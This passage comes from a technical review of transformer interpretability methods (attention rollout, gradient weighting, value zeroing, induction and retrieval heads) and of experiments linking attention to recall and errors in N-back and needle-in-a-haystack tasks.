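Rollout gives the same map whichever answer the analyst wants to explain. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) objected to this in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. They also objected that rollout cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it, so contributions that should cancel may add up and give irrelevant tokens high scores. They argued that simple averaging blurs the signal because it ignores the different roles of the layers. Their method passes relevance scores back from the answer through every part of the network and combines them with gradients.

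A year later they published a simpler version. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly the score y of a chosen answer would respond to a change in that weight. They set negative products to zero and average over heads:

Ā = meanₕ (∂y/∂A × A)⁺

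Starting from the identity matrix, they then update a relevance map R at each layer:

R ← R + Ā R

Heads whose weights have no effect on y, as measured by the gradient, contribute nothing. Multiplying Ā by R accounts for mixing in lower layers, as in rollout.

Most of the tests used models that process images. In one, the experimenters removed patches from photographs in order of their scores and tracked an image classifier's accuracy. The gradient-weighted map did modestly better than rollout. When they removed the lowest-scoring patches first, accuracy should have stayed high, so a larger area under the accuracy curve is better. The area was 45.6 for raw attention in the last layer, 53.1 for rollout and 54.6 for the gradient-weighted map. When they removed the highest-scoring patches first, the areas were 24.0, 20.1 and 17.3, where lower is better.

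The methods differed much more when used to outline objects that an object detector had found. The gradient-weighted map had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 5.6 for raw attention and only 0.1 for rollout, even though rollout had come close to the best method in another model.

The map depends on a chosen answer, which makes it appealing for studying recall. After an error, an analyst could compute one map for the answer the model gave and another for the correct one, and see whether different tokens support them. But because the method sets negative products to zero, the map for the correct answer leaves out any reduction in that answer's score caused by a lure.

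Eggen and colleagues also multiply attention weights by positive gradients, but they average the products over all layers and heads:

M = (1/LH) Σ (A × (∂y/∂A)⁺)

Here L is the number of layers and H the number of heads in each. They then use M to calculate each token's credit. Because they average the layers instead of multiplying them, M assigns a position's credit to its original word, regardless of what lower layers have mixed into that position. The plain mean has the same limitation.

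### Value zeroing

The methods so far all reconstruct a token's contribution from recorded quantities. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, instead remove the contribution and measure the change. To find out how much position i uses position j in one layer, they set the value vector of j to zero in every head and recompute the layer's output at i. The queries and keys stay as they were, so the attention weights do not change. The score is the cosine distance between the two outputs:

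C(i, j) = 1 − cos(x̃ᵢ without j, x̃ᵢ)

The comparison comes at the end of the layer, so it includes the residual connection and the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately after attention and contains most of a layer's parameters. The method assumes that the distance between outputs reflects how much a token matters.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences in which one cue word determines a grammatical form. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they masked "do", which has to agree with "pictures". BERT chose the right form 96% of the time before any further training, so it must generally have used the cue. Raw attention still ranked the cue word worse than random scores did. Across the layers, value zeroing highlighted the cue more than the other methods did.

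They also repeated Abnar and Zuidema's blank-out test, using rollout to combine each of the scores below across layers. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the blank-out score.

| Score combined by rollout | BERT as released | BERT after training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weight and vector length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
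| Weight and vector length, with residual connection and normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing has the highest correlation, but at 0.31 it still leaves much of the ranking unexplained. Rollout, which uses ordinary attention weights, scores slightly below zero here, though it reached 0.71 on a similar grammatical task in Abnar and Zuidema's small model. The models differ in several ways, but attention to special tokens probably explains part of the gap. In the one sentence that Mohebbi and colleagues examined closely, the attention-based scores tended to concentrate on the classification token.

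Value zeroing intervenes on the model, so it gives stronger evidence than a recorded attention weight. However, it shows only that a position's vector changes, not that the answer does. It can also miss a source token whose information is available from a second position. Combining the layers by rollout reintroduces rollout's assumptions.

None of these works tested its method on a decoder language model. Abnar and Zuidema, Brunner and colleagues, Sun and Marasović, and Mohebbi and colleagues all used encoders, in which every position can also attend to later tokens. In 2025, Eggen and colleagues still used BERT and an image model. The reasons for distrusting raw weights also apply to decoders, because the underlying arithmetic is the same, but the methods may rank differently there.

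### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are a particular problem when averaging attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues discuss Clark and colleagues' earlier suggestion that a BERT head attends to the separator token when no other token is useful to it. The short vectors at the separator and the effective attention in the middle layers support this suggestion.

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term attention sink in 2023 in work on decoder language models, where the sink is usually the first token. The first position suits this role because every later position can attend to it and it can attend only to itself. Its residual stream therefore never contains anything from later text, so high attention to it cannot be an indirect way of retrieving a later word.

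Sinks lower the average weight on the source token and can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a model has 100 heads. Ninety-nine of them give 0.95 to the first token and spread the rest evenly over 50 other tokens, including the source token, which receives 0.001 from each. The remaining head retrieves the answer and gives the source token 0.80. The mean weight on the source token is

(99 × 0.001 + 0.80) / 100 ≈ 0.0090

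Now suppose that the retrieving head misses the source token entirely, while the other 99 reduce their weight on the sink to 0.50. Each now gives the source token 0.01, and the mean rises to

(99 × 0.01 + 0) / 100 ≈ 0.0099

The mean over all heads is higher on the trial where retrieval failed, so an analyst who relies on it could conclude that attention had nothing to do with the error.

Leaving out the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 can exaggerate how much a head takes from the other tokens. A head that gives 0.99 to the sink and 0.008 to the source token would have a weight of 0.80 on the source token after rescaling. On the map, it would look the same as a head that actually gave the source token 0.80, although the first head's contribution is a hundredth as large if the value vectors are of equal length. Removing the sink without rescaling avoids this problem. Multiplying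 each weight by the length of its value vector also avoids it, provided that the sink's value vectors are short in that model.

### Choices that affect the result

An attention figure is hard to interpret unless the analyst states which tokens count as the source. A name or number may span several tokens, and its information may be mainly in the last one or in a token that follows. Sun and Marasović used the first piece of a word split into several tokens, and where a text had several tokens of the same type, they took the one with the highest weight. These conventions are reasonable, but summing over all the pieces would give different results. If a three-token name receives weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.6 and the mean is 0.2. The sum favours long answers, while the mean penalises them if a head needs only one of the tokens.

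The position from which the analyst measures attention also matters. The translation experiment shows how much the results can change between the step that predicts a word and the step after it. For an N-back answer, the analyst could measure from the current letter or from the last token before the answer. The model may retrieve the source letter at one of these positions and use it at the other.

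Comparing attention weights across texts of different lengths also requires a baseline. A position that can attend to 100 tokens gives each an average weight of 0.01, so a weight of 0.05 on the source token is five times the average. If the position can attend to only 10 tokens, the same weight is half the average.

Analysts should report which layers and heads they included in a combined attention figure, whether it is a mean or a maximum, and whether they kept, removed or rescaled the attention sink. If they chose heads for their strong attention to the source token, they should also report whether the figure comes from the same trials they used to choose those heads. The head with the highest weight among many ranks first partly by chance, so its weight will tend to be lower on new trials.

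## Attention heads that copy earlier tokens, 2021 to 2024

A measure that combines all of a model's attention heads can hide the few that retrieve the answer. From 2021 onwards, researchers studying the internals of trained transformers looked instead for individual heads with a recognisable function. Several of the heads they found copy tokens from earlier in the text. For these heads, attention should closely match recall, because the head makes the token with the most weight more likely to come next.

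### The induction head

Elhage and colleagues described the best-known type, the induction head, in small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. It continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. In the lower layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The residual stream at "Dursley" now also records that the word before it was "Mrs".
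2. In the higher layer, the induction head computes its query from the current "Mrs" and its keys from these records. The query matches the key at "Dursley", so the weight goes there, and the value vector and output matrix raise the probability of "Dursley".

An induction head attends to a token only because of the token before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the attended token's own identity hardly affects where the head attends. A map of the induction head's attention weights connects "Mrs" to "Dursley" but omits the lower head that made the match possible.

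Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour so that they could find them in larger models. They ran each model on a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token in the first sequence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's probability (copying).

They then followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text, by how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which means the model gave the correct 500th token roughly 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th token. Induction heads formed during the same period. Models with only one layer showed no such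 rise and formed no induction heads.

The coincidence in time could have another cause. Models might learn at that moment to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key mixes in the key of the position before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns the mixing share σ(α), which lies between 0 and 1. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they had without it. Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. In small models without feed-forward networks, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models,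 so the evidence for those models was mainly correlational. In later theoretical work, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay the formation of these heads.

### The same attention with different effects

Some heads in the larger models met the definition and did more than copy. One head in a 40-layer model attended from a word in a translation to the word in the original that should be translated next. On random sequences, it scored 0.85 for prefix matching (the average share of attention on the expected token) but only 0.20 for copying. When the model translated, the head didn't always directly raise the probability of the right word. Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers process its output further.

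In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that induction would predict, but make the model less likely to output it. On an attention map, they would look the same as induction heads.

A copying head can cause an error even when it attends where it should. Olsson and colleagues tested their models on the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models predicted "Potter" worse after induction heads had formed, because the heads correctly matched "Mrs" to its earlier uses and so raised the probability of "Dursley".

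### Recalling a list of nouns

An induction head should let a model repeat a list word for word. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, tested this with short stories in which a character writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. For every noun they computed the surprisal, −log₂ P, where P is the probability that the model gave the noun. Surprisal on the second list as a percentage of surprisal on the first measures recall:

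repeat surprisal = (mean surprisal, second list / mean surprisal, first list) × 100

The calculation leaves out the first noun of each list. A value of 100 means the first list did not help the model predict the second, while a value near 0 means it predicted the second almost perfectly. The table gives the medians for lists of ten unrelated nouns.

| Model | Same list again | Same nouns in a new order | New nouns |
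|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| 12-layer transformer trained on Wikitext-103 | 88% | 92% | 99% |

GPT-2 retained both the nouns and their order. Its recall barely changed when Armeni and colleagues lengthened the text between the lists from 26 to 435 tokens. A second transformer with the same architecture but a much smaller training corpus had worse recall, so the architecture alone does not produce good recall. With random weights, surprisal on the repeated list stayed at 100% of its level on the first list.

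Armeni and colleagues compared these models with an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its hidden state keeps. The LSTM had more parameters than either transformer and predicted ordinary text about as well as the Wikitext transformer. With 26 tokens between the lists, its surprisal fell by only about 5%, and only when both lists came from one category, such as birds. The order of the nouns made no difference. The researchers concluded that the LSTM kept the gist of the list, while the transformers could look up individual words.

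To test whether GPT-2's recall of earlier nouns depended on attention, researchers shuffled the rows of the query and key matrices in all twelve layers. For lists of ten related nouns, repeat surprisal rose from 3% to 90%, and the model no longer distinguished the original order from a new one. Shuffling changes where the heads attend but leaves the matrices that produce the value vectors intact, so it tests the attention weights more directly than ablating whole heads would. However, it disturbs every head, so the upper layers receive abnormal input and the model probably loses much more than recall.

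Results from smaller transformers trained on Wikitext-103 are harder to reconcile with the induction account. Two layers are enough for an induction head, but the three-layer model's repeat surprisal was 85% whether or not the order changed, and only the six- and twelve-layer models were sensitive to order. The training data may explain the difference, since Wikitext-103 has a little over 100 million tokens and Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about 10 billion. Armeni and colleagues did not examine individual heads, so their results can't settle whether it does.

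### Induction heads and human episodic memory

When people recall a list of words in any order, each word they recall tends to bring up another that stood close to it, more often one that came after it than one that came before. Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared this tendency with the attention of induction heads. They used the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), a standard account of such recall. In CMR, a context vector t drifts as each word arrives:

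tᵢ = ρ tᵢ₋₁ + β tᵢᴵᴺ

Here tᵢᴵᴺ is the context that word i brings with it, β sets how fast the context drifts, and ρ keeps the vector's length at 1. Recalling a word brings back its context, which resembles the contexts of its neighbours and so acts as a cue for them. Recall can follow the list in exact order when β = 1, but when β is around 0.7 it usually moves forwards and sometimes skips words, as people do.

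Ji-An and colleagues showed that CMR is structured much like a second kind of induction mechanism, which Olsson and colleagues had seen evidence of in GPT-2. In this mechanism, a head in a lower layer finds the earlier copy of the current token and retrieves its *position*. The induction head then attends to the position after that one.

They also fitted CMR to the attention of individual heads in twelve models, including three with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the twenty strongest induction heads, the mean squared error averaged 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. CMR also fitted some heads that attend to the earlier copy of the token itself. These are not induction heads in the usual sense, so a close fit does not identify a head's function.

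The fit uses the scores before the softmax, so the resemblance to people is weaker than it looks. A score 3 points higher gets about 20 times the weight after the softmax, so a gentle, human-like slope in the scores can become a single sharp peak in the attention weights.

Ji-An and colleagues removed the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best. In most of the models they tested, this reduced in-context learning on ordinary web text more than removing random heads did. They cautioned that other heads may compensate for the removed ones, and that some other property of the removed heads could have caused the loss.

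### Removing the preference for the next item

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues at Indiana University then tested the effect on the models' output. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), they gave GPT-2-sized models a list of 500 tokens in random order, followed by a repeat of the middle token. The models assigned a much higher probability to the token that had followed it in the list than to the others. Ablating the induction heads, about 5% of all heads, eliminated this difference, while ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect.

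In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and averaged over 5,000 random orders. The table gives the probability of the next item in the list for five of their eight models. "Instruct" marks versions trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | 1 induction head removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
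|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, instruct | 0.0430 | 0.0142 | 0.0687 |
| Qwen, instruct | 0.0042 | 0.0002 | 0.0059 |
| Gemma, instruct | 0.0035 | 0.0016 | 0.0144 |
| Gemma, base | 0.0676 | 0.0021 | 0.0048 |
| Llama, instruct | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0017 |

In the Qwen model, the preference nearly disappeared, and removing random heads did not have this effect. The result for the base version of Gemma is less convincing because removing random heads also destroyed most of its preference. Llama had hardly any preference to begin with. Unlike people, the models raised the probability of the next item but barely raised that of the other neighbours.

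Bajaj and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, replacing the scores of the chosen heads with their mean. Each head then spreads its attention evenly over the text but keeps its value vectors. The preference fell again, but by less. This supports the causal claim that what these heads contribute depends at least partly on their attention weights.

In a second task, the models were given nine lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and had to copy a tenth. The instruct version of Llama gave the next letter in the right order 98% of the time. This fell to 28% when 50 of its induction heads were removed and to 90% when 50 random heads were removed. With 100 heads removed, it was 12% for induction heads and 21% for random heads, so the damage was no longer specific to induction heads.

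### The needle test and the retrieval score

Repeating a list is a special case of recall because the current token indicates which one comes next. A question about a long document usually gives no such cue. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, an experimenter inserts a short sentence, the needle, into a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

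Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to look for heads that carry the needle into the answer. As the model writes each token of its answer, a head counts as having copied it if two conditions hold:

1. The token the model writes occurs in the needle.
2. The input token with the head's highest attention weight lies in the needle and is that same token.

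If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copied, then

retrieval score of head h = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues used three combinations of question, needle and haystack. They tested each at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 depths, which gave about 600 instances per model. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score over all instances exceeded 0.1.

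The tests covered open models from 2023 and early 2024 in the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, with 6 to 34 billion parameters, and a mixture model built from eight 7-billion-parameter components. At every model size, about 3% to 6% of heads passed the threshold for copying, while between 45% and 73% scored zero. In one 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 12 heads copied at least one needle token in every context tested, while weaker heads responded only to certain phrases, such as "eating a sandwich".

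The same heads copied earlier tokens in a base model and in versions further trained for long texts or conversation, and the heads' scores in these models correlated at more than 0.8. Between models from different families, the correlation was less than 0.1, which is unsurprising because nothing makes separately trained models develop the same function in the same head.

### Masking the retrieval heads

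To test whether the models needed these heads, Wu and colleagues masked them in order of their scores and ran the needle test with new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads from outside the group lowered scores much less. The answers also deteriorated in stages. With some of the retrieval heads masked, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit Dolores Park. With all of them masked, the answer was still fluent but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge.

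Masking retrieval heads also impaired the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on more realistic tasks. Wu and colleagues asked it questions about recent news articles, which it could not have known from training. Masking retrieval heads cut its F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1% in two comparisons, while masking random heads had no significant effect. On general knowledge and mathematics problems, masking made little difference when the model answered at once, but masking retrieval heads lowered its performance considerably when it wrote out its reasoning first. Wu and colleagues found that it typically overlooked information given in the question.

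These results show that the models depended on a small group of heads to retrieve information from long texts. They are weaker evidence about the attention weights, because masking removes whole heads. Bajaj and colleagues' mean-score intervention tests the weights more directly, but they tried it on induction heads in a different task.

### Where the heads attended when the answer was wrong

Wu and colleagues also looked at what the retrieval heads did when a model failed, and they distinguished three types of error:

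| Error | The answer | The retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete retrieval | gives only part of the needle | miss the part that the answer omits |
| Hallucination | is fluent but made up | attend mostly to the first token |
| Wrong extraction | comes from an irrelevant passage | are active, but on the wrong passage |

In hallucinations, the heads attend to the first token, a common attention sink, which suggests that they matched nothing to copy. In wrong extractions, they matched the wrong text. The attention weights of a few selected heads track the failure in both cases, as expected if attention explains errors. Dinh and colleagues conjecture that hallucination occurs when the match succeeds but the content is missing. This does not fit these cases, where the match itself appears to have failed.

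Wu and colleagues describe the patterns without saying how many errors followed each one, so the share of failures that misdirected attention could explain is unknown. They also did not redirect the attention on failed trials to test whether this corrected the answer.

The heads' attention is informative just before the model writes its first wrong word. Once the model has written "visit the Golden", the natural next word is not in the needle, so heads that copy from the needle have nothing to copy for the rest of the sentence. Their attention to the first token at that stage could be a consequence of the error.

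Wu and colleagues report that retrieval heads are inactive, or only partly active, when the model hallucinates. This part of the finding is true by definition, because a head counts as active only if the model writes a token from the needle, and a made-up answer contains few of those. The observation that the heads attended to the first token is not true by definition, because attention weights are measured regardless of what the model writes.

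### Literal copies by the most attended token

The retrieval score records which token ranks first but not by how much. Suppose the model writes "sandwich". A head that puts an attention weight of 0.11 on "sandwich" in the needle and less on every other token gets full credit. A head that puts 0.45 on "sandwich" and 0.50 on the first token gets none, although it gives the source token about four times as much weight. If the value vectors at the first token are short, the second head may well contribute more to the answer.

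The score also requires a literal copy. If the needle contains "forty" and the model answers "40", the answer does not raise any head's score. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found would not score either, since it attends to a word in one language while the model writes in another. In the N-back task, the usual answer is "match" or "no match", not the source letter, so the score could not detect the head that retrieved the letter.

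Wu and colleagues' retrieval score may credit heads that did not find the needle, the passage the model must retrieve. Once the model has written "Dolores", an ordinary induction head will attend to "Park" in the needle and get credit for copying it. If the needle has ten different tokens, such a head could in principle score 0.9 by copying every token after the first, without contributing to the search that the question required. Wu and colleagues regard retrieval heads as distinct from induction heads, but their score does not separate finding a passage from continuing it. This is one reason later studies looked for other ways to identify retrieval heads.

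## Small transformers trained on the N-back task, 2024 and 2026

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) ran the first N-back experiment on a language model, in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, and examined only the model's answers. They gave the task to the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, one letter per turn. For each N from 1 to 3, the model completed 50 series of 24 letters, each with 8 matches. Its d′ fell steeply as N rose and reached about 1, their chosen threshold for a capacity limit, at 3-back. Human performance also tends to drop markedly at N = 3, a resemblance they called striking.

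The decline persisted when the model got feedback on every answer, and when it had to explain each answer after giving it. With random symbols around the letters, d′ was so low at every N that it no longer declined significantly. GPT-4 did much better, though its d′ also fell as N rose. Six open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters did badly throughout, but Hu and Lewis warn that some may have been doing an easier task.

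In another version, the model had to remember the position of an X in a grid. At 2-back, d′ was reliably above 1 on a 7 × 7 grid but not on a 3 × 3 grid. Gong and colleagues suggested that items interfere less in a larger grid. A larger grid probably also produces fewer lures. If the positions are random, an X lands on the same square as a given earlier one about one time in 9 on the small grid and one time in 49 on the large one.

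OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's internals, so none of this could show what the model attended to. Gong and colleagues ended by recommending research into the role of self-attention.

### One layer and one head

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, took up this suggestion with transformers small enough to inspect completely. They started from executive attention theory in psychology, which holds that people's working memory is limited by how well they control their attention despite interference, rather than by storage. They suspected that self-attention might limit transformers in a similar way.

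Gong and Zhang's main model has one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward network. A final linear step turns the head's output into a score for "match" and a score for "no match". This design avoids most of the problems with attention maps in larger models, because there are no lower layers to mix information across positions and no other heads to average over. Each model learned the task for only one N, so misinterpreted instructions could not cause errors. Gong and Zhang trained 50 models for each N on 800 series of 24 letters and tested them on 200 others.

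Accuracy fell significantly between N = 1 and N = 3. Over an extended range up to N = 6, it fell roughly with the logarithm of N. At the start of training, each position spread its attention almost evenly over the available letters. Over ten passes through the data, attention became concentrated on the letter N steps back. This happened faster at early positions in the series, and attention at later positions remained more spread out. Accuracy at a position rose along with its attention weight on the letter N steps back, most clearly at 2-back and 3-back.

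Gong and Zhang measured the spread of a whole attention map by its total entropy:

H = −Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j. Position i adds 0 to the total entropy if all its weight is on one token. It adds the most, log i, if its weight is divided equally among the i positions it can attend to. As N increased, total entropy rose and accuracy fell.

They inferred that a larger N makes it harder for the model to learn to attend to the right letter, so its attention spreads out and it makes more errors. In the abstract they write only that this spread might cause the limit, but elsewhere they write that the failure to concentrate attention leads to the decline. This is the precision account of failed recall. As Gong later formulated it, the softmax cannot concentrate enough weight on the source token, so some of the weight goes to its neighbours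 and the model retrieves one of them instead. The account would explain why people and models make so many false alarms on lures at N−1 and N+1. It is a much stronger claim than a correlation, because it treats badly placed attention as the cause of the errors.

### What the correlations leave open

Gong and Zhang recorded the attention weights but did not change them. Much of their evidence comes from plotting accuracy against attention during training, when many things about a model improve together. Olsson and colleagues had the same difficulty with induction heads and changed the architecture to test the connection.

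Comparing total entropy across values of N is also a problem because the total covers all 24 positions, including the first N, which have no source token. The right answer at those positions is always "no match", so attending to any particular letter does little to help the model. If attention were spread evenly there, these positions would add nothing to the total at N = 1, about 1.8 nats at N = 3 and about 6.6 nats at N = 6. Some of the rise in entropy could therefore come from positions where there is nothing to recall.

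Entropy also ignores where the weight falls. Suppose a position can attend to ten tokens, gives one of them 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Its entropy is

−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log(0.1/9) ≈ 0.54 nats

whether the favoured token is the source token or a lure. A position that divides its attention equally between the current letter and the source letter has a higher entropy, 0.69 nats, although it attends to exactly the two letters that the task requires it to compare.

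For some tasks, evenly spread attention is the best solution, so high entropy is not a fault in itself. *Boule or Baguette* (2026) studies a small transformer trained on transitive inference, which requires combining relations between pairs of items to infer the relation between items further apart. In that setting, equal weights are favourable in theory, and the trained model's weights were very close to equal across 1,000 examples.

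Gong and Zhang's larger models are also evidence against a general capacity limit. They trained variants with two layers and with two or four heads per layer, and most of these exceeded 95% accuracy at every N. Because accuracy still declined slightly, they concluded that the capacity limit lies in the nature of transformers. But the larger models performed well with the same softmax, so most of the smallest model's difficulty may come from having only one layer and one head. Gong and Zhang cautioned against direct comparisons with pretrained language models.

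A causal test on small transformers was possible. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) trained two-layer models with two heads per layer on a task other than N-back. The model keeps track of two registers, each holding one symbol. For each new item, it says whether the item's symbol matches the one in a named register, and it follows an instruction to store or ignore the new symbol. In a model that answered every test question correctly, the second-layer heads gave 70.2% of their attention to the item last stored in the relevant register.

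Traylor and colleagues then changed the query to specify the other register, while leaving the value vectors in place. Attention moved to the item stored in that register, and the answer changed to match in every case. This is good evidence for the causal claim in that model. They also trained 20 more models, which all answered at least 94% of questions correctly. In some of these, patching the keys or queries produced the expected answer only about half the time, so a model can do well on the task without relying on the same mechanism.

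### Softmax dispersion

The precision account draws on a mathematical property of the softmax. No token gets a weight of exactly zero, so each additional token takes a share from the others. If the source token's score is higher than the scores of K competitors by Δ, its weight is

1 / (1 + K e^(−Δ))

For this weight to be at least 1 − ε, the lead must satisfy

Δ ≥ log(K(1 − ε)/ε)

At the last letter of a 24-letter series, the model splits its attention between the source token and 23 others, including the last letter itself. For the source token to get a weight of 0.9, its attention score must be about 5.3 higher than the others'. With 100,000 other tokens, it must be about 13.7 higher.

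The required lead grows slowly, but the scores cannot grow without limit. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if the gap between the highest and lowest scores stays within a fixed bound δ, no weight can exceed e^δ/n, where n is the number of tokens. Every weight therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows, an effect called softmax dispersion. They also proved that such a bound exists for any transformer with a finite vocabulary whose heads attend to the whole text.

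They measured the gap in two versions of Gemma, Google's open language model, on a program file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap averaged 5.7 across the heads of the 2-billion-parameter version and 5.8 in the 7-billion version. In a text of that length, a head with a gap of 5.7 can give a single token at most about 7% of its attention. However, the largest gap in the smaller model was 14.8, which is enough for more than 99%, so the average is a poor guide to what a few specialised heads can do.

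Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with a single head to find the largest of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Lowering the temperature of the softmax when attention was too spread out raised accuracy with 1,024 items only to 57.7%. They warned that this can also reduce accuracy, because the wrong item may have the highest score.

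Dispersion is a problem for long inputs, but the N-back series always has 24 letters. The positions that have a source token come slightly later on average when N is larger, so they have a few more competitors. Between N = 1 and N = 6, this raises the lead needed for a weight of 0.9 by only about 0.2. The precision account therefore explains the decline only if models become worse at distinguishing the right distance from its neighbours as N grows.

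### Why finding the letter is not enough

In October 2026, Gong, who worked on both earlier N-back studies, tested this assumption on 300 models of the same minimal design, 50 for each N from 1 to 6. These models saw new series at every training step instead of the same 800. Their d′ still fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6, so the small training set does not explain the decline. If both kinds of trial were equally hard, these values would mean about 91% and 86% correct answers. This decline is much gentler than ChatGPT's, although the set-ups differ.

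Gong's main argument is that a model with this architecture can attend to the right letters and still be unable to compare them. The model has no residual stream and no feed-forward network, so its decision is a weighted sum of contributions from the letters. Suppose it always gives weight a to the current letter and weight b to the source letter. If u(x) is how strongly letter x pushes the decision towards "match", then, leaving aside effects of position, the decision score is

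r = a u(current letter) + b u(source letter)

Take a series with only the letters f and k. Adding the scores of the two matching pairs gives the same total as adding those of the two non-matching pairs:

r(f, f) + r(k, k) = r(f, k) + r(k, f) = (a + b)(u(f) + u(k))

Therefore, no values of u can make both matching pairs score higher than both non-matching pairs. A linear readout of fixed attention weights cannot test whether two letters are equal.

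The comparison must therefore happen in the attention weights. An attention score depends on the current letter and the earlier letter together, so it can change when they match. Gong splits each score into a content term, which depends on the two letters, and a position term, which depends on the distance between them. A match changes the content term, which moves weight towards or away from the source token. The value vectors contain information about position as well as letters, so this shift in weight changes the decision.

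Gong also derives a bound on how well such a model can separate the two kinds of trial:

|mean r on matches − mean r on non-matches| ≤ u_max (D₁ + D₂)

D₁ and D₂ measure how far the attention weights depart from any chosen fixed pattern on matches and non-matches, respectively, and u_max is the largest contribution one item can make. If attention doesn't respond to the letters, both distances can be zero, so matches and non-matches must have the same mean score. Their scores may still vary differently around that mean, which can leave a little sensitivity.

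### Editing the weights

Gong then edited the attention of the 300 trained models and the 420 variants that differed in width, amount of training data or weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small.

| Attention after the edit | d′ |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.70 at N = 1, 2.18 at N = 6 |
| Fixed split between the current letter and the source token | within 0.07 of zero at every N |
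| Content term removed from the scores | within 0.04 of zero |
| Position term removed from the scores | between −0.28 and −0.03 |
| Model's own weights on the two relevant letters, all others removed | 0.63 at N = 1, 1.32 at N = 6 |
| Sharpened with a temperature of 0.67 | 2.20 at N = 1 |

With a fixed split, the model performs at chance even though an attention map would look ideal, with all the weight on the two letters that matter. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changes the weights and leaves the value vectors alone. Location is still necessary. When the position term is removed, the model cannot distinguish a repeat at distance N from a repeat at any other distance.

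The models also use the attention weight on the other letters. When Gong removed it, the false-alarm rate at N = 1 rose from 0.03 to 0.67. This explains why sharpening the attention, which should help under the precision account, lowered d′ at every N from 1 to 5 and raised it by at most 0.06 at N = 6.

The account's more specific predictions also failed. Gong measured how much higher the position term is at distance N than at N−1 or N+1. When a lure and a source token carry the same letter, they differ only by this margin, so the lure gets e^(−margin) times the source token's weight. If dispersion caused the decline, the margin should shrink as N grows, but it rose from 4.5 at N = 1 to 6.7 at N = 5, then fell to 3.6 at N = 6. Even with a margin of 3.6, a letter at a neighbouring distance gets less than 3% of the weight it would get at the right distance. Across the 300 models, the margin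 had almost no relation to d′ (rank correlation −0.05) or to false alarms on lures (−0.03).

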